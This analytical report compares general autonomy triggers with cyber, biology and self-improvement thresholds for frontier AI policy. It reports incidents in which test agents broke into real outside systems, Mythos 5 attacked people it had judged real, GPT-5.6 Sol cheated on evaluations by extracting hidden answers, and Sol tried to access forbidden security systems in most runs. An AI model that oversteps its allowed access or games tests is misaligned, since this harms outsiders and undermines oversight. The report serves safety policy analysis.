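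This happened partly because AISI had misconfigured some of the runs, which led the agent to wrongly conclude that it couldn't succeed within the rules. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, either. But some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. This suggests that the behaviour may not disappear as models get better at recognising what is real. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

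Neither of OpenAI's cyber levels describes this case well. The agent's plan depended on persuading a stranger over several exchanges, and it failed because the stranger was careful. OpenAI's Long-range Autonomy category fits better because it covers deceiving people, but it has no threshold.

### How much hacking skill the agents needed

Supporters of domain thresholds can reasonably reply that the agents were hacking. An agent with a long horizon and no cyber skill could not have broken into Hugging Face however long it tried. On this view, the incidents show that OpenAI should have set stricter requirements at a lower level of cyber ability, and they give no reason to switch to a threshold for general autonomy.

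The reply is largely right in the Hugging Face case. The agents used several previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI describes the abilities involved as state of the art.

Other incidents required much less skill. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into outside organisations' systems during cyber tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the models in the first three cases to come to light used only basic hacking techniques. The fourth case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, six months before the Hugging Face break-in.

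Nearly every recent model would meet a cyber threshold low enough to include basic techniques. Such a threshold would work much like a general trigger, because it would not separate models with unusual hacking skill from the rest.

After finding the fourth case, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, many from work unrelated to cybersecurity, and found no other incident as serious. This supports the view that the danger so far has been concentrated in cyber work. However, the first stage of the search looked for signs of internet access, so it was not designed to find damage a model did inside the company's own systems.

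All of these incidents happened while testers were asking models to hack something, with cyber safeguards off, so it is not surprising that the harm was hacking. An agent under similar pressure in a finance test might have falsified accounts instead, but nobody has published a comparable test of that.

### How fast cyber horizons are growing

If cyber ability rises with general ability, a general trigger could replace a cyber one. Several groups have measured time horizons on cyber tasks using the same idea as METR, so the two abilities can be compared.

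AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time by 2025, up from just over 10% in early 2024. AISI estimated at the time that the cyber horizon was doubling every eight months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI had cut this estimate to 4.7 months by February 2026. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that a separate study by the firm Lyptus Research, which worked with ten security professionals, found slower growth.

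| Period | Doubling time, cyber tasks | Doubling time, METR's software tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 9.8 months (Lyptus) | About 6.4 months, to 2025 |
| Since 2024 | 5.7 months (Lyptus) | About 3 to 3.6 months, depending on the tasks |
| Since late 2024, at 80% success | 4.7 months (AISI) | 4.2 months (AISI's calculation) |

On AISI's figures, the cyber horizon would grow about sixfold in a year and the software horizon about sevenfold, which is nearly the same pace. The Lyptus figures imply a wider gap, though the two groups used different tasks and models.

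Claude Opus 4.6 also had a shorter horizon on cyber tasks than on software tasks. Lyptus found that it could complete cyber tasks of about three hours half the time, while METR put its software horizon at about twelve hours. Some of that difference arises because Lyptus limited models to processing and producing about two million tokens (fragments of words) per task. Taken at face value, the results put the cyber horizon two doublings behind, so a general trigger set at twelve hours would give a generous nine to eleven months of lead time before models could manage twelve-hour cyber tasks.

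That changed a few months later, when an early version of Anthropic's Mythos series, Claude Mythos Preview, completed all six of AISI's longest cyber tasks on every attempt. Each task would take an expert more than eight hours, and the longest would take twelve. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks on small company networks, though those networks had no active defenders. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from around the same time, was only two to three months ahead. A general trigger calibrated on the average gap between software and cyber would have given much less warning of a model like Mythos Preview.

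AISI's tasks, like METR's, had become too easy to measure the strongest models well. The newest models succeeded so often that AISI could calculate a horizon for them only by capping each attempt at 2.5 million tokens. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and few human timings for those.

This helps explain why OpenAI did not base its decision about Astra on a time horizon. Its experts gave the model specific hardened systems and watched it break into them. Such a demonstration is still informative once models have saturated the benchmarks, and it does not require estimating how long a person would have taken. Domain thresholds therefore have a practical advantage at the highest capability levels, where general measures are currently weakest.

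### Whether a general trigger would have fired sooner

METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, two weeks before the break-in. It shows how well a general trigger would have worked for one of the models involved. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs in which it cheated.

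| How METR counts the cheating | Sol's 50% horizon | Trigger at 8 hours | Trigger at 40 hours | Trigger at 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | Fires | Does not fire | Does not fire |
| Leaves those runs out | 71 hours | Fires | Fires | Does not fire |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Fires | Fires | Fires |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement, and the 95% interval for the middle one runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. It judged from other evidence that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research. A company using the usual method and a threshold of one working week would have found Sol below the threshold.

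Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring what a model can properly accomplish, but not for a safety trigger. A model that cheats more often gets a shorter horizon and looks safer, even though the tendency to get round the rules of a test was what led to the Hugging Face break-in.

METR did report the cheating, and found it somewhat reassuring. It reasoned that if such obvious misbehaviour was coming to light, OpenAI would probably detect worse tendencies too. But although an OpenAI team had noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, the people who handled the outage in early July did not understand its significance, and the tests resumed.

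An eight-hour trigger would have fired for Sol under any method. It would also have fired for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and by summer probably for every leading model, though most of them did nothing comparable. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the trigger requires. A halt would have been very disruptive. A rule requiring developers to isolate and monitor every test in which such a model uses tools would have been far less disruptive. It would probably also have stopped the break-in early, since the agents often wrote in their reasoning that their actions were outside their task. OpenAI adopted roughly this rule in August for every model at least as capable as Sol. AISI (2026) goes further and now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

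But measuring a single agent's horizon would still not have captured the effect of 1,200 agents pooling their work. METR's definition of a long task deliberately excludes jobs that people could split up, and the agents in July split up much of their work. A trigger meant to catch this effect would have to measure groups of agents, and none of the published horizons does that.

Neither kind of trigger measures a model's willingness to break out. After the incident, OpenAI built a test from the hardest of the July exercises, with tempting security systems nearby that the model was not supposed to touch. Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to get into them in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI had by then trained Astra to respect such limits, and the test closely resembles an incident the company had studied in detail, so Astra might do worse in an unfamiliar setting.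 Still, any threshold based on ability would rank Astra as more dangerous than Sol because it was the better hacker.

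## Biology: expert knowledge, help for novices and autonomous agents

In the cyber incidents of 2026, AI agents carried out the harmful steps themselves. Building a biological weapon still requires a person to obtain materials, do the lab work and keep trying for months. The model may contribute a few minutes of good advice when that person is stuck. A model that can't sustain a long task can therefore still be dangerous, which makes biology the hardest case for a general autonomy threshold.

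### Novices, experts and the current thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compared the biology thresholds of six companies. All six had slightly different versions of the same threshold, which a model reaches when it significantly helps people with little scientific training to obtain, make or use a biological weapon. Four of the six, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had further thresholds, mostly covering help for people who already have the training and might create something new.

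| Company | Help for novices with known agents | Help for experts with new agents |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** (in force since April 2025) | High: meaningful help to someone with a basic technical background, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. A model also reaches Critical if it can make a known or new threat with laboratory equipment and no human |
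| **Anthropic** (July 2026) | Significant help to people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree in making or obtaining a weapon and using it | Replaces the rare specialist whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit |
| **Google DeepMind** (wording of May 2025) | Significant help to a "low-resourced actor" that substantially increases the ability to cause mass casualties | No separate level |

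OpenAI measures help against a fixed baseline year because comparing each model with whatever was already available might make every release look like a small step, even as the total help grew large. The Frontier Model Forum makes this point, and also concedes that nobody has defined "significant", so each company decides how much help is too much.

### Anthropic's change of May 2026

Until May 2026, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons covered models that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers. It now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains the new threshold using a hypothetical team with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs from top universities. The team would ordinarily have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists to design and release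 a weapon as damaging as COVID-19. A model crosses the threshold if the team could succeed with the model instead.

Anthropic said the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern". There is a reasonable case for the change, since nearly any good research assistant helps a trained biologist significantly. The old wording could therefore have caused a false alarm over a model that reads papers quickly and fixes code.

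But the change mattered almost at once. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic said its models might give significant uplift to relevant attackers but did not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, saying they might give that uplift would have come close to admitting that the models had crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz objects that the new version covers only substitution. A model might also help in other ways, for example by letting a team of ordinary specialists test ten times as many ideas, without matching any world-leading specialist.

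This matters less than one might expect because Anthropic already applies its ASL-3 protections, including filters that block dangerous exchanges, at the novice threshold. If a model crossed the novel-weapons threshold, Anthropic would apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of use and prepare advice for policymakers on the most likely routes to such a weapon.

Testing for substitution is difficult. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, found that Anthropic's case for placing that model below the threshold rested mostly on exercises run by people. The model had failed to show strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. METR also finds these qualities the hardest to measure, so a general autonomy threshold would not avoid the problem.

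### How late a general trigger would have been

Anthropic first released models with its stronger biology safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI followed in July, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could carry out tasks on a computer, as High capability in biology. The leading models at the time had time horizons of only about 1.5 to 2.5 hours.

A general trigger set at eight hours would have fired in February 2026, about nine months after Anthropic introduced its safeguards. One set at a working week would have fired in the second half of 2026. A company could have chosen one hour instead, but would have had no reason to without first looking at biology. That trigger would have applied to every leading model released since, regardless of its knowledge of pathogens.

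Giving good advice counts as a short task on METR's scale, even if the person asking could not have continued without it.

OpenAI, by contrast, found that misuse would take weeks or months of sustained interaction, so its monitoring looks for patterns over time, according to *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. That is a good reason for optimism about detection, but it doesn't support a threshold based on general autonomy. The user supplies the persistence, so even a model with a one-hour horizon can answer questions every day for three months.

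The early alarm did not guarantee good safeguards. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters did not run on traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access. The Next Web reports that many of the outside vendors who vetted these people could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February 2026 from "very low" to "low".

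OpenAI's later changes are harder to date. Constantin wrote in August 2026 that OpenAI had tightened its controls in June as its models neared Critical, the top level for biology. In June, OpenAI published a policy plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), which promised access for vetted institutions along with more testing and monitoring. It also released GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, initially only to a set of trusted organisations, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Neither step shows that a model had neared Critical. Constantin may have been thinking of OpenAI's June 2025 announcement, *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, which said that upcoming models would probably reach High and described new safeguards.

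### Written tests against experts

The companies acted partly because models had begun to outperform specialists on written tests. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical laboratory problems. Each question comes with several statements, and the person or model must pick out all the true ones. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could look up anything, but could not ask a colleague or an AI. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026).

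A high score does not prove that a model can help a novice. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested whether AI helps novices on eight sets of written and computer tasks. Ten people without a science background alternated between using AI and using the internet alone. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, each worked under only one of these conditions. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

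Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with an expert baseline, they also beat experts who had only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

The study was small and everyone knew who had AI, but the effect is probably too large for these weaknesses alone to explain. Judging by written evidence, a threshold for novice uplift looked overdue in the summer of 2025.

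### The laboratory trial

A trial in a real laboratory that same summer gave a very different result. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks, ranging from measuring small volumes of liquid to producing a harmless virus. Nobody taught them the techniques. The models ran without their safety filters, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

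The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three central tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Rate the researchers had planned for on the central tasks | 40.4% | 18.8% |

The difference on the central tasks was far from statistically significant, and the difference in growing cells narrowly missed significance. Participants with AI who succeeded at growing cells did so about six days sooner on average, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A pooled analysis, which the researchers added after seeing how few people had finished, estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62.

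Only nine people finished the central tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have detected it only about 36% of the time. The result is better evidence against a very large uplift than against a modest one.

The trial also left out many of the difficulties a real attacker would face. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and they did the tasks separately instead of running one project from start to finish. But an attacker could work for longer than eight weeks and could become much better at using the models. Participants with AI averaged 23 prompts a day, but 40% of them never uploaded a picture, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

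Estimating the actual danger from a laboratory result is a separate problem. Forecasters in a companion study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat trial showed fivefold uplift. They probably expected obstacles outside the laboratory to limit the effect of the added skill.

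### Why the two kinds of evidence disagree

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that the need for manual skill, which text can't supply, was only part of the explanation. They reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks for one task that began with planning on a computer. The original analysis had credited 56 people in the AI group with getting the planning right, but only 12 completed the task, which made the bench work look like the main obstacle.

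Many of the 56 had asked for both right and wrong materials, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people in the AI group had a plan that could have worked. If the 12 successes came from those 29, the success rate at the bench was about 41%, not 21%. That may be too high, because the others might have done worse even with a correct plan. But the models had often given bad advice on a step that required no hands-on work.

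The same generation of models had beaten 94% of expert virologists on a test. One likely reason for the contrast is that experts write the test questions precisely and include the relevant details. A novice may leave out the detail that matters, and can't tell when the answer is wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2026 models handle poor prompts much better than the 2025 models did, and no longer make the mistakes that held participants back. They expect a new trial to show more uplift.

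Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that inexperience is a weak defence in any case. They separate routine techniques, which people can learn in days or weeks, from the ability to diagnose undocumented failures, which takes years. The trial gives this some support, since more than half of the participants without AI learned to grow cells. But almost nobody in either group completed the whole sequence, which shows the limits of the argument.

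This means a model can score high enough on written tests to cross a knowledge-based threshold well before it is much use to a beginner. Judged by the trial alone, the safeguards of 2025 look unnecessary. If newer models really have stopped making the serious mistakes, the safeguards look more like they arrived about a year before they were needed. That would be a good result for a domain threshold, but nobody has yet run the trial that would settle the question.

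Waiting for such trials before acting would be a poor policy. This one finished in August 2025 and appeared in February 2026, when the models it used were out of date. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends a new trial every six months to check the written tests, and says companies should build safeguards before a trial shows they are urgently needed.

Expert-written questions resemble what an expert would ask, so the scores are probably a better guide to expert uplift than to novice uplift, but the widely shared threshold is for novices. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that expert uplift matters more and will come first. Researchers have no comparable laboratory trial of experts, and one would be much harder to run because the outcome of interest is something new.

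### Agents that do biological research

The discussion so far has treated the model as an adviser, but models can also work as agents. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. The new system's function was still unknown in early October.

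How independently the agents worked is in dispute. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research in Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought a more likely explanation was that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic has said that it did not train Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team cannot see them.

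If Mestre is right about the guidance, people made the important choices and the agents did the work. The 950 agents worked 21 hours each, for a total of about 20,000 hours, or roughly ten years of full-time work for one person. A single agent's time horizon would not reflect this combined work, nor would it have reflected that of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

Agents have also helped to design proteins. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black describe 2025 work in which AI agents independently built software that used specialised biology models to design working nanobodies (small antibody fragments). They also point to early cases in which AI plans experiments and people carry out the physical work.

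These results are the best biological evidence for a general trigger, because the agents ran on general-purpose models. Righetti and colleagues argue that such agents are blurring a distinction that biosecurity specialists used to make. Chat models would help more people reach a known level of danger, while specialised biological models would help experts exceed it. An agent that can run the specialised models does both, and a sufficiently capable one could also help to remove the safeguards on those models or build new models. Programming skill, which is most of what METR measures, would then become a source of biological risk.

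How much coding agents can add to dangerous biological capabilities depends on data. Righetti and colleagues estimate that the protein-structure model AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million to train in 2021, but that its training data took decades to collect and cost about $12 billion. If dangerous capabilities need new data of that kind, better coding agents will make little difference. Nobody knows which biological problems are limited by data in this way.

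General and biological capabilities do not always advance together, either. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found the model highly capable in biology, but with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump. The testers also found a serious fault in an early version, which rarely refused requests for help getting round the screening of DNA orders when the separate filters were turned off. OpenAI supplied an updated version, which refused every such request. Measuring the model's time horizon could have shown that it was powerful, but finding this fault required a specific test.

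Companies have also begun to measure autonomy within biology. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an evaluation of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out alone, using harmless organisms. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks that require agents to interpret raw experimental data. These evaluations address the weakness of METR's tasks in this domain because they test persistence at relevant biological work. However, they still test planning and interpretation, while the novices in the 2025 trial also had to do the work by hand.

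### Whether autonomy changes who could cause harm

An agent could do the planning and analysis for a lone novice, including the computer step that so many participants in the trial failed. It would be much less likely to forget what happened last week or to ask the wrong question. The novice would still have to obtain materials and do the physical work, unless automated laboratories did that work. Autonomy would probably widen the group of potential attackers, but by less than the written tests imply.

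The change could be larger for a small team with some training. Such a team already has people who can work at a bench but lacks specialists and time. Hundreds of agents could make up for much of the missing time and perhaps some of the missing expertise. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns this kind of team, but it covers only the replacement of specialists. A team that gained ten years of competent labour in a day could become far more dangerous without crossing the threshold.

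A measure of autonomy could help fill this gap if it covered groups of agents and biological work, but a simple time horizon covers neither.

An autonomy measure also would not distinguish a weapons programme from medical research, which domain safeguards already struggle to do. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom. Sophisticated attackers can present dangerous work as such research, so filters strict enough to stop them will also stop some legitimate scientists. WDBO (2026) reports that Anthropic, in a review of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, found unnamed actors trying to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons.

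An agent that made a pathogen without human help would remove the need for a human attacker. OpenAI's Critical level covers that case, but neither the enzyme search nor the nanobody work came close to it. For now, an agent still needs suppliers and laboratories to carry out a plan that could hurt anyone. Righetti and colleagues therefore want governments to require DNA screening and restrict access to the most dangerous datasets, since both measures would still work if an agent had bypassed every filter in the model.

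## The proposal to halt at a time horizon of two months

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post from May 2026, proposes that OpenAI halt development when a model's 50% time horizon, on METR's measure, passes two months. An independent body would decide whether a model had crossed that line. A threshold stated as a length of time suits biology badly, because a person does most of the work of keeping a long project going, but it suits AI research better, since models do long stretches of that work themselves.

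The two-month figure comes from the post's assumption that a good researcher without AI needs about that long to write a paper that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, will accept. The post calls the figure "somewhat arbitrary" and perhaps too permissive, but argues that it matters more for a company to commit in advance to something concrete. One reader wanted to stop at once, arguing that each new model makes a later pause harder. The reply was that people will accept a future red line more readily than one drawn today.

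### The complaints about OpenAI's limit

OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement requires a halt when a "superhuman research-scientist agent" exists, or when progress has run at five times the 2024 pace for several months. The post mainly objects that this is too late. It estimates that about three years of progress at the 2024 pace would occur before the halt, assuming that "several" means six months and that the pace jumps straight from normal to fivefold.

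Those assumptions give two and a half years of progress, since five times six months is 30 months. If "several" means three months, they give 15 months. But a sudden jump is unrealistic, and assuming one leaves out the progress made while the pace climbs. If the pace rose from normal to fivefold over a year, by the same percentage each month, that year alone would contain another two and a half years of progress. The total would then be about five years, so the complaint still holds after the correction.

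According to the post, Anthropic chose a twofold speed-up as its threshold. The comparison with OpenAI makes Anthropic look better than it should, because crossing Anthropic's threshold leads mainly to reports and outside review, while crossing OpenAI's leads to a halt.

Either of OpenAI's two triggers is enough for a halt, and the superhuman agent is likely to come first, because such an agent would probably exist before a company had spent half a year at five times the normal pace. The post also says that readers can basically ignore this trigger, since by then it would be too late to act, but the trigger's real weakness is that OpenAI gives no test for it.

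The second complaint is that OpenAI certifies itself. According to the post, outside groups tested GPT-5.5 for biology, cyberattack and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests), but none tested it for self-improvement. That gap has since narrowed. METR measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in June, and METR (2026) assessed the research ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. METR found a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

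The Mythos assessment also shows how far such work is from what the post proposes. METR took no payment, but it relied partly on a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary. The conclusions date from 23 September but appeared on 9 November. At the current pace, time horizons grow by about a third in that time. A body with the power to order a halt would have to work faster and be independent of the company.

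On measurability, the post is right that OpenAI defines neither "generational improvement" nor "several months", but it goes too far in suggesting that a fivefold acceleration might already lie within the measurement error. Its evidence is an Epoch AI estimate of how quickly training algorithms improve, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The top of that interval is about three times the bottom, so a fivefold change is larger than the interval's range. METR has since estimated the acceleration in Anthropic's benchmark scores at a factor of 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. With the same relative error, a true fivefold acceleration would be measured as between four and seven. But METR needed eleven weeks and a great deal of internal data for this estimate, and it measured an index of benchmarks, which OpenAI's wording does not mention.

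The post also objects to a clause that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable model without comparable protection. To use the clause, OpenAI must say publicly that it is doing so, stay more protective than the competitor, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. A limit in hours would still be subject to this clause unless OpenAI exempted it.

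### When a model would cross the line

If horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, the time left before a threshold is

months left = D × log₂(H / h)

D is the doubling time in months, H is the threshold in hours, and h is today's horizon in hours. Faisal reports a doubling time of 3.6 months and that the leading models had reached a horizon of about a working week by 20 November 2026, so h is about 40.

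The value of H depends on what "two months" means. METR counts hours of human work. Two months of full-time work is about 334 hours, which is 8.35 times today's horizon, or just over three doublings. Two calendar months, counted round the clock, are about 1,460 hours, which is 36.5 times today's horizon, or a little over five doublings.

| Meaning of "two months" | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
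|---|---|---|
| 334 hours of work | 11 months (October 2027) | 21 months (September 2028) |
| 1,460 hours by the clock | 19 months (June 2028) | 36 months (November 2029) |

The sensible reading of "two months" is working hours, because the post bases the number on how long a researcher takes to write a paper, and researchers don't work around the clock. But the post's forecast of "roughly, hopefully, two years to prepare", at a doubling time of 3.5 months, fits calendar months better. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's time-horizon estimate for the strongest model that spring, an early Claude Mythos Preview, as "at least 16 hours". At that doubling time, the horizon would take 23 months to grow from 16 hours to 1,460 hours (two calendar months), but only 15 months to reach 334 hours (two months of working time). Either "two months" meant calendar time, or the forecast overstated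 OpenAI's preparation time by about eight months.

### How far the date moves

If the measured horizon is off by a factor of two, the crossing date moves by one doubling time, which is now 3.6 months. The table starts from October 2027 and shows how the date moves when the known uncertainties are varied one at a time.

| Change | Effect on the crossing date |
|---|---|
| Require 80% success in place of 50% | 9 months later |
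| Use OpenAI's internal research tasks in place of METR's | 14 months later |
| Allow for a systematic error of 2.3 times in the human times | 4 months earlier or later |
| Count people's failed attempts at the tasks | 1 to 2 months earlier |
| Revise the task set as much as METR's January revision moved GPT-5 | 2 months earlier |

The first row assumes that the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons has not changed since GPT-5. The second assumes the same growth but starts from a horizon of just under three hours, which OpenAI's published success rates imply. The third and fourth use the errors that ErnestScribbler calculated. The growth rate is more certain, and its error of less than 10% would change the date by only about a month.

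The starting date also matters a little, because METR plots each model at its release. If the 40-hour model came out two months before November, the trend crosses the threshold two months sooner.

A company can specify the unit and the success rate in one sentence of its policy, but the task set is harder to settle. If the company freezes the set, models will become too capable for those tasks to measure. If it lets METR keep renewing the set, the threshold will move with each renewal, and METR renewed the set in both January and November 2026.

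### The record of the forecasts

A trend does give a kind of warning that a pass-or-fail test lacks. A developer whose model fails to break out of a hardened browser learns little about whether the next model will succeed, but one whose model has a 40-hour horizon knows that it is about three doublings from the two-month limit. Any measure with a scale can give this warning, however, including a domain measure such as the UK institute's cyber horizon.

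The warning's usefulness depends on the forecast's accuracy, and people who track these numbers professionally have predicted both too much and too little progress. Ryan Greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, reports that this did not happen. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours, and models did not reach eight hours until the following February.

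Ajeya Cotra then erred the other way, with a forecast that was too low. In January 2026, the long-run trend pointed to a time horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra raised that to 24 in case growth had sped up. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about half that within weeks. Cotra reconsidered less because of that estimate, whose interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, than because of the tasks behind it. The model had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably.

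In March, Cotra withdrew the January forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December, if anyone could still measure it. If the reported 40 hours is right, the horizon will be roughly 50 hours at the end of the year. That would make the January forecast about half the true figure and the March guess about double it, though the comparison is rough because METR changed the tasks in between. Each forecast would then be off by one doubling, or about three and a half months. An error of that size in either direction over the next year would mean the horizon reaches two months anywhere from July 2027 to February 2028.

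The AI 2027 team, which published a detailed scenario of AI progress up to that year, has a similar record. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace the team had predicted, a figure the team later raised to about 75%. But the team had also overestimated the doubling time. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened the estimate from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, and the figure reported in November was shorter still.

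### Whether the fast trend will last

The seven-month doubling time in the table is a serious possibility. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, forecasts a return to that pace in 2026 or 2027. Developers made quick gains after 2024 by using much more computing power for reinforcement learning, which had started from a small base. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the computing budget, it can grow only as fast as that budget does. The post notes that computing power and time horizons both used to grow by a factor of three to four a year, which is about the rate a seven-month doubling gives.

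Some readers of that post cited the 80% horizons. One argued that these had risen steeply up to OpenAI's o3 and then returned to their earlier slope, and another that Opus 4.6 sat on the straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2. On that view, the startling 50% figures were partly noise. The post's writer replied that the 50% plot showed no such slowdown and wanted to wait for more models. More models have since been released, and the reported 3.6 months shows no slowdown at 50% so far.

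Progress could also speed up. If AI's help with research cut the doubling time to 1.8 months, a model would cross 334 hours in May 2027, and the developer would have only half the warning time it had planned on.

### Whether two months comes in time

The stronger doubt is that a halt at two months may come too late. *METR Time Horizons* guessed that a six-month horizon, about 1,000 hours of work, would probably be enough for AI companies to roughly double the speed of their research. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had already roughly doubled by October 2026, mostly because of AI. The leading horizons were then about a working week. If METR is right about the cause, the speed-up arrived at a horizon some 25 times shorter than the guess, and three doublings of the horizon before the proposed halt.

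The forecasters behind AI 2027 shortened their timelines in response to METR's finding. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, even the most bullish of them gave only even odds of this happening before 2029. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement perhaps less than a year away.

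If those forecasts are right, a halt in October 2027 would come at about the same time as the danger. On the calendar reading, the halt would come well after the danger. OpenAI's "superhuman research-scientist agent" would also exist by October 2027, so the new limit might trigger no earlier than the one the post proposes to replace. The forecasts may be wrong, as earlier ones were, and the acceleration at Anthropic may have another cause. But to leave a year for preparation before models reach two months, the threshold would have to be about 33 hours, which the leading models have already passed.

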